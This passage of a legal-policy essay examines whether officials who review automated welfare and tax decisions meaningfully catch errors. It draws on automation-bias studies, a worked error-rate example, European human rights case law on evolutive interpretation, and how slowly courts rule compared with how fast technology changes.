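Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, but did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. The advice still influenced the results. Participants who decided alone favoured women, while those using the generic AI, which favoured men, discriminated against women.

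Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The distinction would matter little to a rejected applicant, because the reviewers ignored much of the advice and still didn't stop the discrimination. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. An official whose office has a savings target may do the same.

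An experiment at the University of Washington found much stronger reliance. Participants chose three of five job applicants to interview, with simulated AI recommendations that had different degrees of racial bias. They followed the bias 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that four of the five applicants had equal qualifications, so nothing in their files contradicted the recommendation. This may help explain the difference from the Dutch results. An official who sees only the registers that the city's system used is in much the same position as these participants.

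How often reviewers catch errors also depends on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82 percent of the errors in which digits were wrong, about 77 percent of those in which the figure came from the wrong row or column, and only 31 percent of those they could recognize only by understanding the reporting rules. They also rejected correct figures. Only 21 percent accepted one correct figure that took specialist knowledge to verify.

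By analogy, an official might easily notice that the system had misread Ms A's rent but miss that her situation does not meet the legal definition of living with a partner. Beck and colleagues also found that participants corrected the AI less often if they had to supply the right figure themselves. Ferrari Zumbini's suggestion that officials give their own reasons only when they depart from a score could have the same effect. Participants in the study who were sceptical of AI made fewer mistakes, while a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

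Most of these participants were not checking the kind of work they do for a living. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Only a minority of the other nine did so, and those studies found much weaker bias than the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions.

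Reviewers are also poor judges of their own checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote computer code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An official's sincere testimony that she checked the file carefully is therefore weak evidence that the check could have found the error. As models become more capable and less of their reasoning is readable, a reviewer can still compare the result with outside evidence but can check less of how the model reached it.

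### Reviewers who know something the software does not

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined real decisions by bail judges in an American city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most were no better than chance. The other 10 percent beat it on accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, and reacted less strongly to dramatic events.

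The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent among children in those families, and the teams did not carry out more investigations overall.

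The social workers did not choose which families to investigate by score alone. Their notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to things it did not measure, such as recent changes in the family. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found similar independence in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Colorado. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and seldom changed a decision to match the tool.

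Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone, but the law did not allow them to test an algorithm without humans. Their experiment compared social workers with and without a tool, while Ms A's lawyer needs to compare software with and without a reviewer. The teams also had information of their own, discussed each case together, and were free to disagree with the score, advantages that a benefit office may lack.

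Without such advantages, adding a human often makes decisions worse than leaving them to the software. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which humans and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy when the AI was better than the human and gained accuracy when the human was better. A reviewer may therefore add less as software improves, although these results do not show that the combination was worse than an unaided human.

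The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *TechDispatch #2/2025* in September 2025. *TechDispatch #2/2025* adopts four conditions from earlier research that are necessary for oversight to work. The reviewer must have a means of intervening, the information needed to evaluate the result, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the decision to be fair. In Poland, a system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019 formally met the first condition, because advisers could change the category. But they had too many clients and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

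To keep reviewers alert, the EDPS also suggests training them on cases that the system got wrong, having two people assess a file separately, or asking for the reviewer's own judgment before showing her the system's. Airport security inserts fictitious threats into X-ray images and tells the screener at once whether she spotted them. A benefit office could do the same with invented files.

Baum and Laux give a reason to ask for the reviewer's judgment first. They note that her value as an independent check may depend on whether she forms her view on her own or through the system. Better tools can also help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not respond. An AI assistant improved their average accuracy by 6 percent and cut the time they spent on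 each requirement by more than a quarter.

### Six thousand cases a week

Review can achieve little even when reviewers catch many errors. In an invented example with assumed rates, twenty reviewers who each work 37.5 hours share 6,000 cases in a week, which leaves 7.5 minutes for each case. The software gets 5 percent of the cases wrong, or 300. The reviewers correct 40 percent of those, or 120, but they also wrongly overturn 2 percent of the 5,700 correct results, or 114. The 180 errors they missed and the 114 they introduced add up to 294, six fewer than the software made.

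Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong results that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of right results that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

When 5 percent of results are wrong and reviewers overturn 2 percent of the right ones, they must correct more than 38 percent of the errors to reduce the total number of errors. If they corrected 80 percent instead of 40, they would fix 240 errors, and the total would fall from 300 to 174. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviewing American food benefits, also assumes a correction rate of 80 percent, but in that simulation an AI tells the reviewer which possible error to look for. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that 80 percent is realistic for wrong digits and optimistic for mistakes about rules.

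The total also doesn't show whom the review helps. If all 6,000 results are proposals to stop a benefit, 120 people keep rent money that the city would have wrongly taken, and 114 keep money they are not entitled to. Most people would consider wrongly stopping a benefit worse than wrongly paying one, although a claimant may also suffer if the city later demands the money back. If they are right, the review does much more good than the fall from 300 errors to 294 suggests.

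Now suppose that better software gets only 1 percent of the cases wrong, or 60. Even reviewers who caught all 60 errors would introduce about 119 new ones if they still overturned 2 percent of the correct results. Reviewers might become more cautious about overturning results as the software improved, but then they would probably miss more of its errors.

### Does the evidence change what the law requires?

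When judges ask whether a right is "practical and effective", as the Strasbourg Court did in *Airey*, they already rely on facts about what happens to people in practice, such as how many had a lawyer. By the same reasoning, if a statute entitles Ms A to have an official review her case, a judge can ask what such reviews usually achieve. If officials with 7.5 minutes and no information of their own seldom correct the system's mistakes, the city has not given her the protection the statute requires.

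On this argument, research helps determine what the law requires. If a judge learns that reviewers need independent information to find errors, she has a reason to treat access to that information as part of the right. As under *Mathews*, she can do this without claiming that any word has changed its meaning.

But the same argument can work against claimants. If the city shows that its software is wrong in 1 percent of cases and that officials make the results worse, it can argue that keeping officials away from the files protects claimants best. Ms A's lawyer could answer that a statutory right to review remains binding until the legislature repeals it. That answer is strong if the statute expressly mentions a human, but weaker if the lawyer inferred the right to a human reviewer from a general guarantee of fairness, on the assumption that humans catch mistakes.

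Human review also serves the claimant's dignity and her wish to be heard, as many of its supporters would point out, and none of the error rates measure this. But that does not justify a review in which someone spends 7.5 minutes on a file and has no contact with the claimant. If dignity is the reason for review, the law should require the reviewer to talk with the claimant, and a judge can check the file to see whether that happened.

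*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that the authority in a hypothetical welfare system should not shift too much of the burden of correcting errors onto applicants. A review process that succeeds only when Ms A supplies years of bank statements and tenancy records may have a good correction rate because she has done most of the work.

Other research on behaviour bears on responsibility, which error rates also do not measure. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases. She thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge, which would make sense if judges expect less blame for releasing someone when the algorithm recommended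 leniency. An official in Ms A's city would similarly risk blame if she wrongly restored the benefit, but not if she stopped it as the system proposed. Naming her as the responsible person does not remove this incentive to follow the proposal.

The more serious objection is that courts handle this kind of evidence badly. In its judgment on air passengers, the Court of Justice treated every match that reviewers had rejected as a false positive, although reviewers can be wrong. The research is also hard to apply. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, warns that even results from field trials may not last, because people may rely on a tool more or less once its error rate changes. Judges in Kentucky released more defendants after risk scores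 became mandatory in 2011, but the effect had almost disappeared within a few years, according to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc.

A judge would therefore be wrong to turn one of these experiments into a rule, such as a minimum of fifteen minutes per file. The EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation. Averages are also weak evidence about a particular official, who may be one of the few who outperform the software.

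Courts can use the research more modestly, to decide what they may assume. Authorities often argue as if the presence of an official showed that someone would have caught a mistake. The experiments give a judge good reason to reject that assumption and ask the city for evidence, although they do not prove that the official in Ms A's case missed anything. The city can test its own reviewers by planting known errors among their files and counting how many they find. Ms A cannot run that test, so she should not lose for lack of results if the city has never run it.

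## How far can interpretation go before it becomes amendment?

Research on reviewers can help a judge decide what an official's check should achieve, but first she has to find a legal duty to provide that check. If she reads the duty into an article of the 1950 Convention, the city will accuse her of amending the treaty. Only the states can amend it, and they are slow. Protocol No. 15, a modest set of changes, opened for signature in 2013 but took effect only in August 2021 because every party had to ratify it.

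Shany begins his article on interpretation with two passages, one from each side of the boundary between interpretation and amendment. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a ban on night work by women covered women in management, whether or not the drafters had thought of them, because the general words were wide enough. In 1966 its successor, the International Court of Justice, refused to fill a gap in a way that would revise the law, writing that "rights cannot be presumed to exist merely because it might seem desirable". Both passages are relevant to Ms A, because nobody foresaw automated decisions in 1950, but a right to human review may be merely desirable.

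### Rights missing from the text

The clearest refusal to add a right is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Johnston and Others v. Ireland* (1986). Roy Johnston had separated from his wife and lived with Janice Williams-Johnston and their daughter. The couple could not marry because Ireland's constitution prohibited divorce. They relied on Article 12 of the Convention, which protects the right to marry, and argued that far more marriages broke down than when the Convention was signed in 1950.

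The Court started from the ordinary meaning of the words, which cover forming a marriage but not ending one. The drafters had taken the article from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but left out the Declaration's reference to equal rights when a marriage is dissolved. Their rapporteur had explained that they meant to guarantee only the right to marry. The Court accepted that judges must consider present-day conditions, but held that they cannot use evolutive interpretation to derive a right "that was not included therein at the outset", particularly where the omission was deliberate. It also noted that when states gave spouses additional rights in Protocol No. 7 in 1984, they did not include a right to divorce.

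In *Babiarz v Poland* (2017), a man wanted to marry his new partner, but his wife opposed a divorce. The Court again read the Convention as giving no right to divorce, although every member state permitted divorce by then. Complete consensus on a practice therefore does not create a Convention right if the text and drafting history indicate otherwise.

Ms A's lawyer can easily answer part of this. Nobody deliberately left human review out of the Convention in 1950, when no machine could decide a benefit claim. The missed opportunity is harder to answer. States knew about automated decisions when they negotiated the Framework Convention on AI, yet they mentioned human review only as an example in the explanatory report. Shany adds that no protocol listing digital rights is under serious consideration for any major regional human rights treaty. Still, Protocol No. 7 supplements the 1950 Convention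 itself, whereas the Framework Convention is a separate treaty that is open to countries outside Europe and preserves rights under other agreements.

The statement about rights missing at the outset is also too broad to take literally. Article 6 does not mention a right to start court proceedings, but the Court found one there in *Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975), because a fair hearing is worthless to someone who cannot bring a case. Wheatley, in *Interpreting the ECHR in light of the increasingly high standards being required*, traces the Court's generous approach to human rights treaties to that judgment, in which it rejected calls for a "cautious and conservative" reading. *Johnston* seems to differ because most people can marry without first getting a divorce, whereas the express right to a fair hearing depends on access to a court. Ms A therefore has a better chance if she argues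 that a hearing or a remedy cannot work without human review than if she claims human review as a separate right.

In *Case of Pretty v. The United Kingdom* (2002), the wording of Article 2, which protects the right to life, limited how far the European Court of Human Rights could interpret it. Diane Pretty, who was dying of motor neurone disease, wanted an assurance that the authorities would not prosecute her husband if he helped her to die. She argued that the right to life included a right to choose death. The Court replied that it could not read the opposite right into Article 2 "without a distortion of language". It also examined her wish under Article 8, which protects private life, but found the ban on assisted suicide justified.

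*Pretty* is only a weak objection to reading a requirement of human review into "fair hearing" or "effective remedy", because that reading does not reverse the meaning of either term. It may be more useful against a government that wants to call a program a "tribunal", because that word has always referred to people.

### A new sphere, or a new example?

Seven months before *Johnston*, the European Court of Human Rights divided ten to seven over the reach of Article 6 in *Feldbrugge v. The Netherlands* (1986). Geziena Feldbrugge had challenged the end of her Dutch sickness allowance. Article 6 applied only if the allowance was a "civil" right, and the judges found no common European view on that. The majority therefore weighed the scheme's features. The state regulated it, made it compulsory and took responsibility for social protection, which suggested public law. But the allowance was Feldbrugge's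 means of subsistence, replaced her wages and worked much like private insurance. The majority thought these private-law features predominated, so Article 6 applied.

The seven dissenters, including the Court's President, wrote that evolutive interpretation may update "variable and changing concepts already contained in the Convention" but may not introduce "entirely new concepts or spheres of application", which they considered a legislative task for the states. They traced the word "civil" to a UN debate in 1949, in which the Danish delegate had warned that an unlimited clause would bring every discretionary decision by officials before a court. They also thought court-like procedures unsuitable for welfare schemes, because these involved many decisions, medical questions and claimants who could not afford lawyers.

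Within seven years of the dissent, the Court had extended Article 6 to benefits that claimants had not paid for. The dissenters' distinction is hard to apply because the result depends on how the case is described. Sickness insurance could be described as a new example of an old concept, "civil rights", or as a new sphere, social security.

Because the majority prevailed, Article 6 already covers Ms A's housing benefit, and she is asking only for an additional safeguard. The dissenters' objection would be stronger if she argued that an official must take the first decision. The Court has consistently let administrative authorities decide first without meeting the requirements of Article 6, so she would be extending the article to a stage it does not regulate.

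The *Feldbrugge* judgment also bears on officials who merely confirm a result. The president of the appeals board had relied entirely on medical experts' reports. The Court observed that he alone was responsible for the decision, even though he only ratified the expert's opinion. It found a violation because he did not hear Feldbrugge or let her see the reports and comment on them. If the Court took the same view of software, the official who confirmed the stop would count as the decision-maker, however little she did. Ms A would then have a stronger case if she complained that she never saw what the official was confirming, rather than that the official did too little.

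### Tax assessments and the word "civil"

In *Case of Ferrazzini v. Italy* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights again considered extending Article 6, and this time it declined. Giorgio Ferrazzini had transferred land to a company he had formed to run farm holidays. In 1987 the tax authorities demanded more tax, and one of his challenges took over ten years at a single level of court. He complained about the delay.

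The Court accepted that it had to consider whether changed attitudes required it to apply Article 6 to tax disputes. As states intervened more in people's lives, it had already applied the article to disputes about land sales, alcohol licences and welfare. But by eleven votes to six, it held that nothing since 1950 had changed the nature of the duty to pay tax, which still belonged to the "hard core of public-authority prerogatives". It added that the living instrument doctrine did not allow it to read Article 6 as if the word "civil" were not there.

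In his *Ferrazzini* dissent, which five colleagues joined, Judge Lorenzen wrote that this reasoning did not convince him. Judge Ress voted with the majority but had a reservation about immediate enforcement. He argued that if the state collects a disputed tax before any court has considered it, the effect can resemble a penalty and may be economically more severe, so Article 6 should not be ruled out from the start.

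Suppose a program concludes that Ms A failed to declare some freelance income, adds 1,000 euros to her tax bill and imposes a surcharge of 200 euros. Under *Ferrazzini*, Article 6 does not cover the dispute about the 1,000 euros. It does cover the surcharge, because the European Court of Human Rights treats tax penalties, even small ones, as criminal for the purposes of the article. The majority confirmed this in *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), although some judges cited *Ferrazzini* in a separate opinion and considered Article 6 inapplicable. The protection is weaker than in ordinary criminal cases. In *Vegotex International S.A. v. Belgium* (2022), the Grand Chamber stated that the guarantees do not apply with their full stringency to tax matters.

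A lawyer could argue that automation is a reason to reconsider *Ferrazzini*. The majority relied on its view that the state had not intervened further in people's civil lives. The state arguably does intervene further when a program infers a person's income from her bank records and takes the money the same day. But even if the Court agreed, Ms A would gain access to a judge rather than to an official.

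Article 8 is more promising for taxpayers, though it concerns the data more than the assessment. In *Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy*, decided in early 2026, the Court found that the Italian tax authority had violated Article 8 by interfering with people's privacy. According to Data Protection Report's *Tax authorities access to individuals banking data* (2026), the judgment shows the need for effective oversight and remedies when authorities seek banking data. A taxpayer could therefore challenge how a program obtained her bank records, even though she cannot use Article 6 to dispute the resulting tax bill.

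### Did states agree on a right or on a rule?

When the text allows a new reading, the Court usually looks for support among the states, and a lack of consensus has sometimes stopped it from going further, as *European Consensus and the Evolutive Interpretation of the European Convention* notes.

A rough count of states supports Ms A's position. The GDPR applies in the 27 EU countries and in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and the United Kingdom has its own version. So 31 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, about two thirds, provide some right to human intervention after a solely automated decision. But 30 of them apply the same regulation, so the figure overstates how many legislatures reached this view independently. The share is also smaller than in *Mugemangango*, where the Court was unpersuaded by a count of 32 out of 38 states.

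The exceptions in these laws can support either side. Ms A's lawyer could say that states agree on the principle and regulate only its limits, just as Article 8 allows justified interferences with private life. The city could answer that states adopted a specific rule for solely automated decisions and let contracts, consent and statutes displace it. The city's answer is convincing if Ms A claims that a human must make the decision, since a legislature can remove that protection with an ordinary statute. It is less convincing if she claims only that she can turn to a human afterwards, because that safeguard survives under the main exceptions, including the one for decisions authorised by law, where the Court of Justice read it in.

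Shany notes that the evidence is also weak because data protection laws generally do not claim to protect everyone in the world or to prevail over most other law.

States can also influence the Court more formally. Protocol No. 15 added a passage to the Convention's preamble that gives states the primary responsibility for securing rights, a principle known as subsidiarity. It also affirms their margin of appreciation, subject to the Court's supervision. The Court had already developed both ideas, and the passage does not mention evolutive interpretation. For human review, the passage may mainly reward careful legislation. If a parliament had examined error rates, debated when an official must look at a case and provided a remedy, the Court would have good reason to respect its choice, more than it would if a city had simply bought a system.

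The states expressed their views again in May 2026, when the foreign ministers of all 46 adopted a declaration on the Convention and migration in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe. Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău Political Declaration* reports that the British government had promised "an updated interpretation" of two articles. Needleman (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, explains that the text does not bind states or amend the Convention, though it may carry political weight.

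The declaration also recognises the Court as the authoritative interpreter, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chișinău Declaration Between State Sovereignty and the protection of human rights*. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Council of Europe calls for human rights vision on migration* reports that the ministers again called the Convention a "living instrument". A commentary published by Strasbourg Observers (2026) suggests that such declarations could have the most influence on the balancing of interests under Article 8, but emphasises that the Court decides how much weight they deserve.

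States have not adopted a comparable declaration on human review. If they declared that an effective remedy against an automated decision includes access to a human, the Court would have better evidence of what they expect than a count of data protection laws can provide.

### Judges who legislate

The critics object to the Court's power to decide these questions as well as to its decisions. Lord Sumption, then a judge of the UK Supreme Court, argued in a 2013 lecture that Article 8 was meant to protect against totalitarian surveillance, and that the Court had extended it to deportation, abortion, landlord and tenant law and much else without any basis in the text. Lord Hoffmann, another senior British judge, had written in 1999 that Britain joined the Convention to set an example to others, not because it expected its own law to change. The dispute became bitter after *Hirst v. the United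 Kingdom* (2005), in which the Court found that a blanket ban on voting by prisoners violated the Convention. The British government did not implement the judgment for more than a decade.

*Is the 'Living Instrument' Approach of the European Court of Human Rights…* (Theil, 2017) defends the approach against the charge that it is illegal. States gave the Court authority to interpret the Convention and undertook to comply with its judgments, but did not prescribe a method of interpretation, and the drafting records do not settle the method. Theil is also sceptical of other defenders' claim that the preamble endorses evolving interpretation. His main argument is that states knew what the Court was doing and kept accepting its jurisdiction. Britain, for example, first allowed individuals to bring cases in 1966 and then renewed its consent for decades.

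This is a good answer to the claim that judges introduced the doctrine without the states' consent. It does less to justify a particular new right, because a government that renews its consent accepts the Court without endorsing every future judgment. The Court's jurisdiction over individual cases has also been compulsory since 1998, so a government that objects can no longer let its consent lapse without leaving the Convention. Theil says he addresses only legality, and a lawful interpretation can still be an unwise use of judicial power.

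Judges can reduce the democratic objection by requiring a result and leaving the means to the state, as they did in *Airey*. For example, a court could require that claimants have an effective way to correct a false inference, which would leave parliament several ways to comply. Prescribing a minimum time for each file would look much more like legislation.

Shany's worry about overloading the right to privacy is also practical, because no single body can properly monitor a right with so many purposes. Making the right to a human decision part of privacy might also harm the new right, because courts could then neglect participation and fairness, which matter more to someone in Ms A's position than keeping information secret.

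He also describes a paradox. The less likely a new treaty seems, the more governments and campaigners insist that the old ones are sufficient, which makes a new treaty less likely still. Shany (2023), *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law*, suggests that a new right against algorithmic decisions may be warranted where adaptation fails, but warns that declaring the old rights unsuitable before a replacement exists could leave people without protection. Ms A needs her rent money now, so her lawyer will understandably use the existing articles even if a protocol would be better.

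### Could the human role shrink?

If common standards can raise the level of protection, as in *Tyrer*, lower standards might reduce it. The United Kingdom has made it easier to automate decisions, and the European Commission tried to turn the GDPR's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a permission to make them. These reforms weaken the evidence for creating a Convention duty of human review, which the Strasbourg Court has not yet recognised.

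The Court has usually described evolution as improvement. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), it classified serious police violence as torture, explaining that the "increasingly high standard" of human rights protection required greater firmness. Wheatley defends this reasoning if the new reading fits both developing practice and the moral values of the Universal Declaration, but he criticises the Court for sometimes using the doctrine to reduce protection. A reading based on looser national rules on automation could fit developing practice but not the Declaration's values.

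Whether the Court has begun to retreat is disputed. It had never openly overruled an earlier judgment in a way that favoured a government, so Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten, in *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?* (2020), searched separate opinions in Grand Chamber cases from 1998 to 2018 for accusations that the majority had done so tacitly. These accusations became significantly more common in the second decade.

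Alec Stone Sweet, Wayne Sandholtz and Mads Andenas replied that dissents are an unreliable measure of what the majority did, and that the judgments do not show a general retreat. Helfer and Voeten defended their method in a rejoinder. The reply seems right about dissents, since a judge who has lost an argument may exaggerate the damage. But dissenters' accusations deserve attention when they can point to a specific requirement that the majority relaxed.

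Sajó (2017) made an accusation of this kind in *Case of Hutchinson v. The United Kingdom*. In 2016 the Grand Chamber had required states to give prisoners serving life sentences specific guidance on what they must do to be considered for release. Months later, it accepted a British rule that allowed release on "compassionate grounds". Judge Sajó objected that these words could not provide the guidance the Court had just demanded. The majority thought British courts had clarified the rule enough. A duty of human review could shrink in the same way if the Court kept the phrase "meaningful review" but accepted less and less as meaningful.

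Better machines could also reduce the human role without any change in the standard. If the Court required only an independent check that can consider new evidence, a state could later replace the official with a separate program and still comply. Better machines would not weaken a duty based on dignity in this way, so the reasons a court gives for requiring a human affect how long the requirement lasts.

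### From secure to doubtful readings

The possible readings of the Convention range from applications of settled case law to a right that probably needs a new protocol.

| Reading | Main support | Main obstacle | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human judge must be able to examine an automated decision about a civil right | Article 6 and the case law on full jurisdiction | *Ferrazzini*, for tax assessments | Secure |
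| The person must be able to see and contest the automated evidence against her | *Feldbrugge*; *Yalçınkaya* | Legitimate secrecy about parts of the system | Strong |
| If a state relies on an official's review as its remedy, the official must be able to change the result | Article 13; *Airey* | Other remedies may make up for a weak review | Strong |
| An automated decision that threatens a home or family life needs an independent check before it takes effect | Articles 8 and 13; *De Souza Ribeiro* | The check may not have to be human | Arguable |
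| A person may request human review after a solely automated decision that seriously affects a Convention right | *Golder*'s reasoning; the GDPR and British law | *Johnston*; limited consensus | Arguable, but less so |
| A human must take every significant decision before it takes effect | The strong argument from dignity | Case law that lets authorities decide first; widespread exceptions | Doubtful |
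| Everyone has a separate right to a human decision, including in tax and visa cases | Shany's case for a new right | *Johnston*, *Ferrazzini* and *Maaouia* | Probably needs a protocol |

The right to request human review afterwards is the hardest to classify as interpretation or amendment. Shany proposes five questions for such cases: whether the drafters left room for future developments, whether the need is old, whether the result would overload an existing right, whether it fits that right's purpose, and whether the states support it. The answers depend on which article Ms A relies on. Under Article 8, her claim would add to a right that is already overloaded. Under Article 13, the wording "effective remedy" is open, her need to have someone consider her objection is old, and the purpose of a remedy is to correct mistakes. State support is incomplete but substantial.

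She would still need an arguable claim that the city had violated another Convention right, such as respect for her home. The city could also offer a remedy that involves no human, and she would find it hard to object to an independent agent that can question her, check new evidence and restore the benefit.

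## What happens when technology changes before a court rules?

Even a well-supported reading of the Convention does not protect Ms A until a court adopts it, and the city can replace its software at any time before then.

### How long the cases took

In five prominent European cases about new technology, between about two and six years passed from the complaint to the ruling.

| Case | Use of the system | Complaint | Ruling | Complaint to ruling |
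|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Marper* | Police took the samples in January and March 2001 | August 2004, to Strasbourg | December 2008 | 4 years 4 months |
| *Glukhin* | August 2019 | January 2020, to Strasbourg | July 2023 | 3 years 5 months |
| SyRI | Officials devised it in 2014 | Early 2018 | February 2020 | About 2 years |
| *SCHUFA* | Before October 2021 | October 2021, reference to the Court of Justice | December 2023 | 2 years 2 months |
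| Uber fine | 2018 to 2022 | 2020 | August 2026, under appeal | About 6 years |

The full delay was often longer. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the two applicants first lost in three British courts. The police took S.'s DNA when he was eleven, and he was an adult by the time he won. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the count starts with the Wiesbaden court's reference, but the woman had already complained to a regulator. Officials devised SyRI in 2014, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020), but Privacy First and the other claimants did not sue until early 2018.

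The Dutch authority dealt with the Uber drivers' complaint in stages. According to CNIL, it fined the company in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and in July 2024 for sending data outside the EU, and turned to the automated decisions last.

AI systems change much faster than this. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown about thirteenfold in the 26 months between the Wiesbaden court's reference and the *SCHUFA* judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described a similar pace for programming tasks that agents complete reliably, whose length grew from under ten minutes to about half an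 hour within a year.

These measures concern programming. A benefit office may run the same rule-based program for decades, but if the city rents its software, the supplier may change the underlying model several times during a single lawsuit.

Such changes make little difference to some cases. *Marper* was about a power to keep data, which better laboratory methods did not change. In *Glukhin*, the technology spread while the case was pending. Moscow had live facial recognition on more than 3,000 cameras in September 2017, on all of its roughly 175,000 by September 2020 and on more than 220,000 in 2022, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). By the time of the judgment, Russia had stopped communicating with the Court and was no longer a party to the Convention.

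The European Court of Human Rights had 59,800 pending applications on 31 October 2026, 12 percent more than at the start of the year, according to its *Statistics* (2026). The backlog had previously fallen from 79,750 at the end of 2016 to 53,450 at the end of 2025, according to its *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026). The growth in 2026 came almost entirely from cases before three-judge committees, which mostly apply settled case law. The number of cases before the larger formations, where a novel claim about human review would belong, fell from 9,300 to 7,300.

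The Court also speeds up cases that it expects to matter beyond the individual applicant. Its President, Mattias Guyomar, said that this "impact" strategy had cut the average time for such cases from 64 months to 28, with a goal of 18, according to the Law Society Gazette's *‘Impact’ strategy cutting ECtHR’s backlog* (2026). Ms A's case might qualify, although only about 125 pending applications had this status at the start of 2026. Even 18 months would allow a sixfold increase on METR's trend, and that is in addition to her years in the national courts.

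### Winning against a system that no longer exists

When the Dutch authority fined Uber, the company objected that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (Vimal, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*). The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms that Uber has stopped the violations.

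A late ruling can still be useful. A large fine may deter other companies, and Ms A would want her missing rent money even if the city had since scrapped the program. But the Uber ruling covers events between 2018 and 2022, so it gives little guidance on current practice. Uber says it now provides human reviews and lets drivers appeal, and the ruling does not settle whether those reviews are meaningful.

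A court's reasoning may also depend on a feature that the next system lacks. Suppose a court annuls the decision to stop Ms A's benefit on the ground that the official could not see how a risk score had weighted her water consumption. By then the city uses a language model agent that uses no risk score and writes a page of reasons for every case. The city will argue that its officials can now read the reasons. The next claimant has to start a new case to show that those reasons may not match what produced the result.

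Judgments about legislation are harder to avoid by no longer using a system. According to Privacy First, several Dutch municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) makes clear that the court ruled on the legislation, which would have allowed further projects elsewhere, so the claimants still had something to gain.

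An authority can also withdraw a tool to prevent a ruling. The British Home Office had used its visa-streaming tool since 2015 (Personnel Today, *Home Office scraps racist immigration algorithm*). Campaigners filed a claim against it in June 2020 (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). On 3 August, government lawyers wrote that the ministry would stop using the tool "pending a redesign" (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*), and it did so four days later. Computer Weekly reported that the ministry promised to finish the redesign by 30 October and planned to assess how the new process would affect equality and data protection.

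This was quicker than any ruling in the five cases, and it benefited future visa applicants. But the ministry said it did "not accept the allegations", as quoted in Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020), and no judge decided whether the tool was unlawful. People who had been waiting for a judgment to cite against their refusals did not get one, and the ministry could still defend similar features in the new process.

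Ending a case this way is harder in Strasbourg. The Court may strike out an application once the matter is resolved, but Article 37 of the Convention requires it to continue examining the application if respect for human rights demands it. An applicant normally remains a victim until the authorities acknowledge the violation and make up for it, so switching off the program would not be enough.

Governments can instead settle with the applicant or, if she refuses, admit the violation in a declaration and offer compensation. In 2025, the Court closed 1,248 applications after such settlements and declarations. The Court can refuse a declaration if the case raises a question it has not answered before, as a first case on human review would.

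### Which past decisions does a new reading affect?

If the Court interprets the Convention in a new way, thousands of earlier decisions may fall short of the new standard. The Court faced this problem in *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979). Under Belgian law, an unmarried mother had to formally recognise her child to establish a legal bond, and the child still had weaker inheritance rights than one born in marriage. Paula Marckx and her daughter Alexandra won their case, which raised doubts about estates that Belgian families had already divided.

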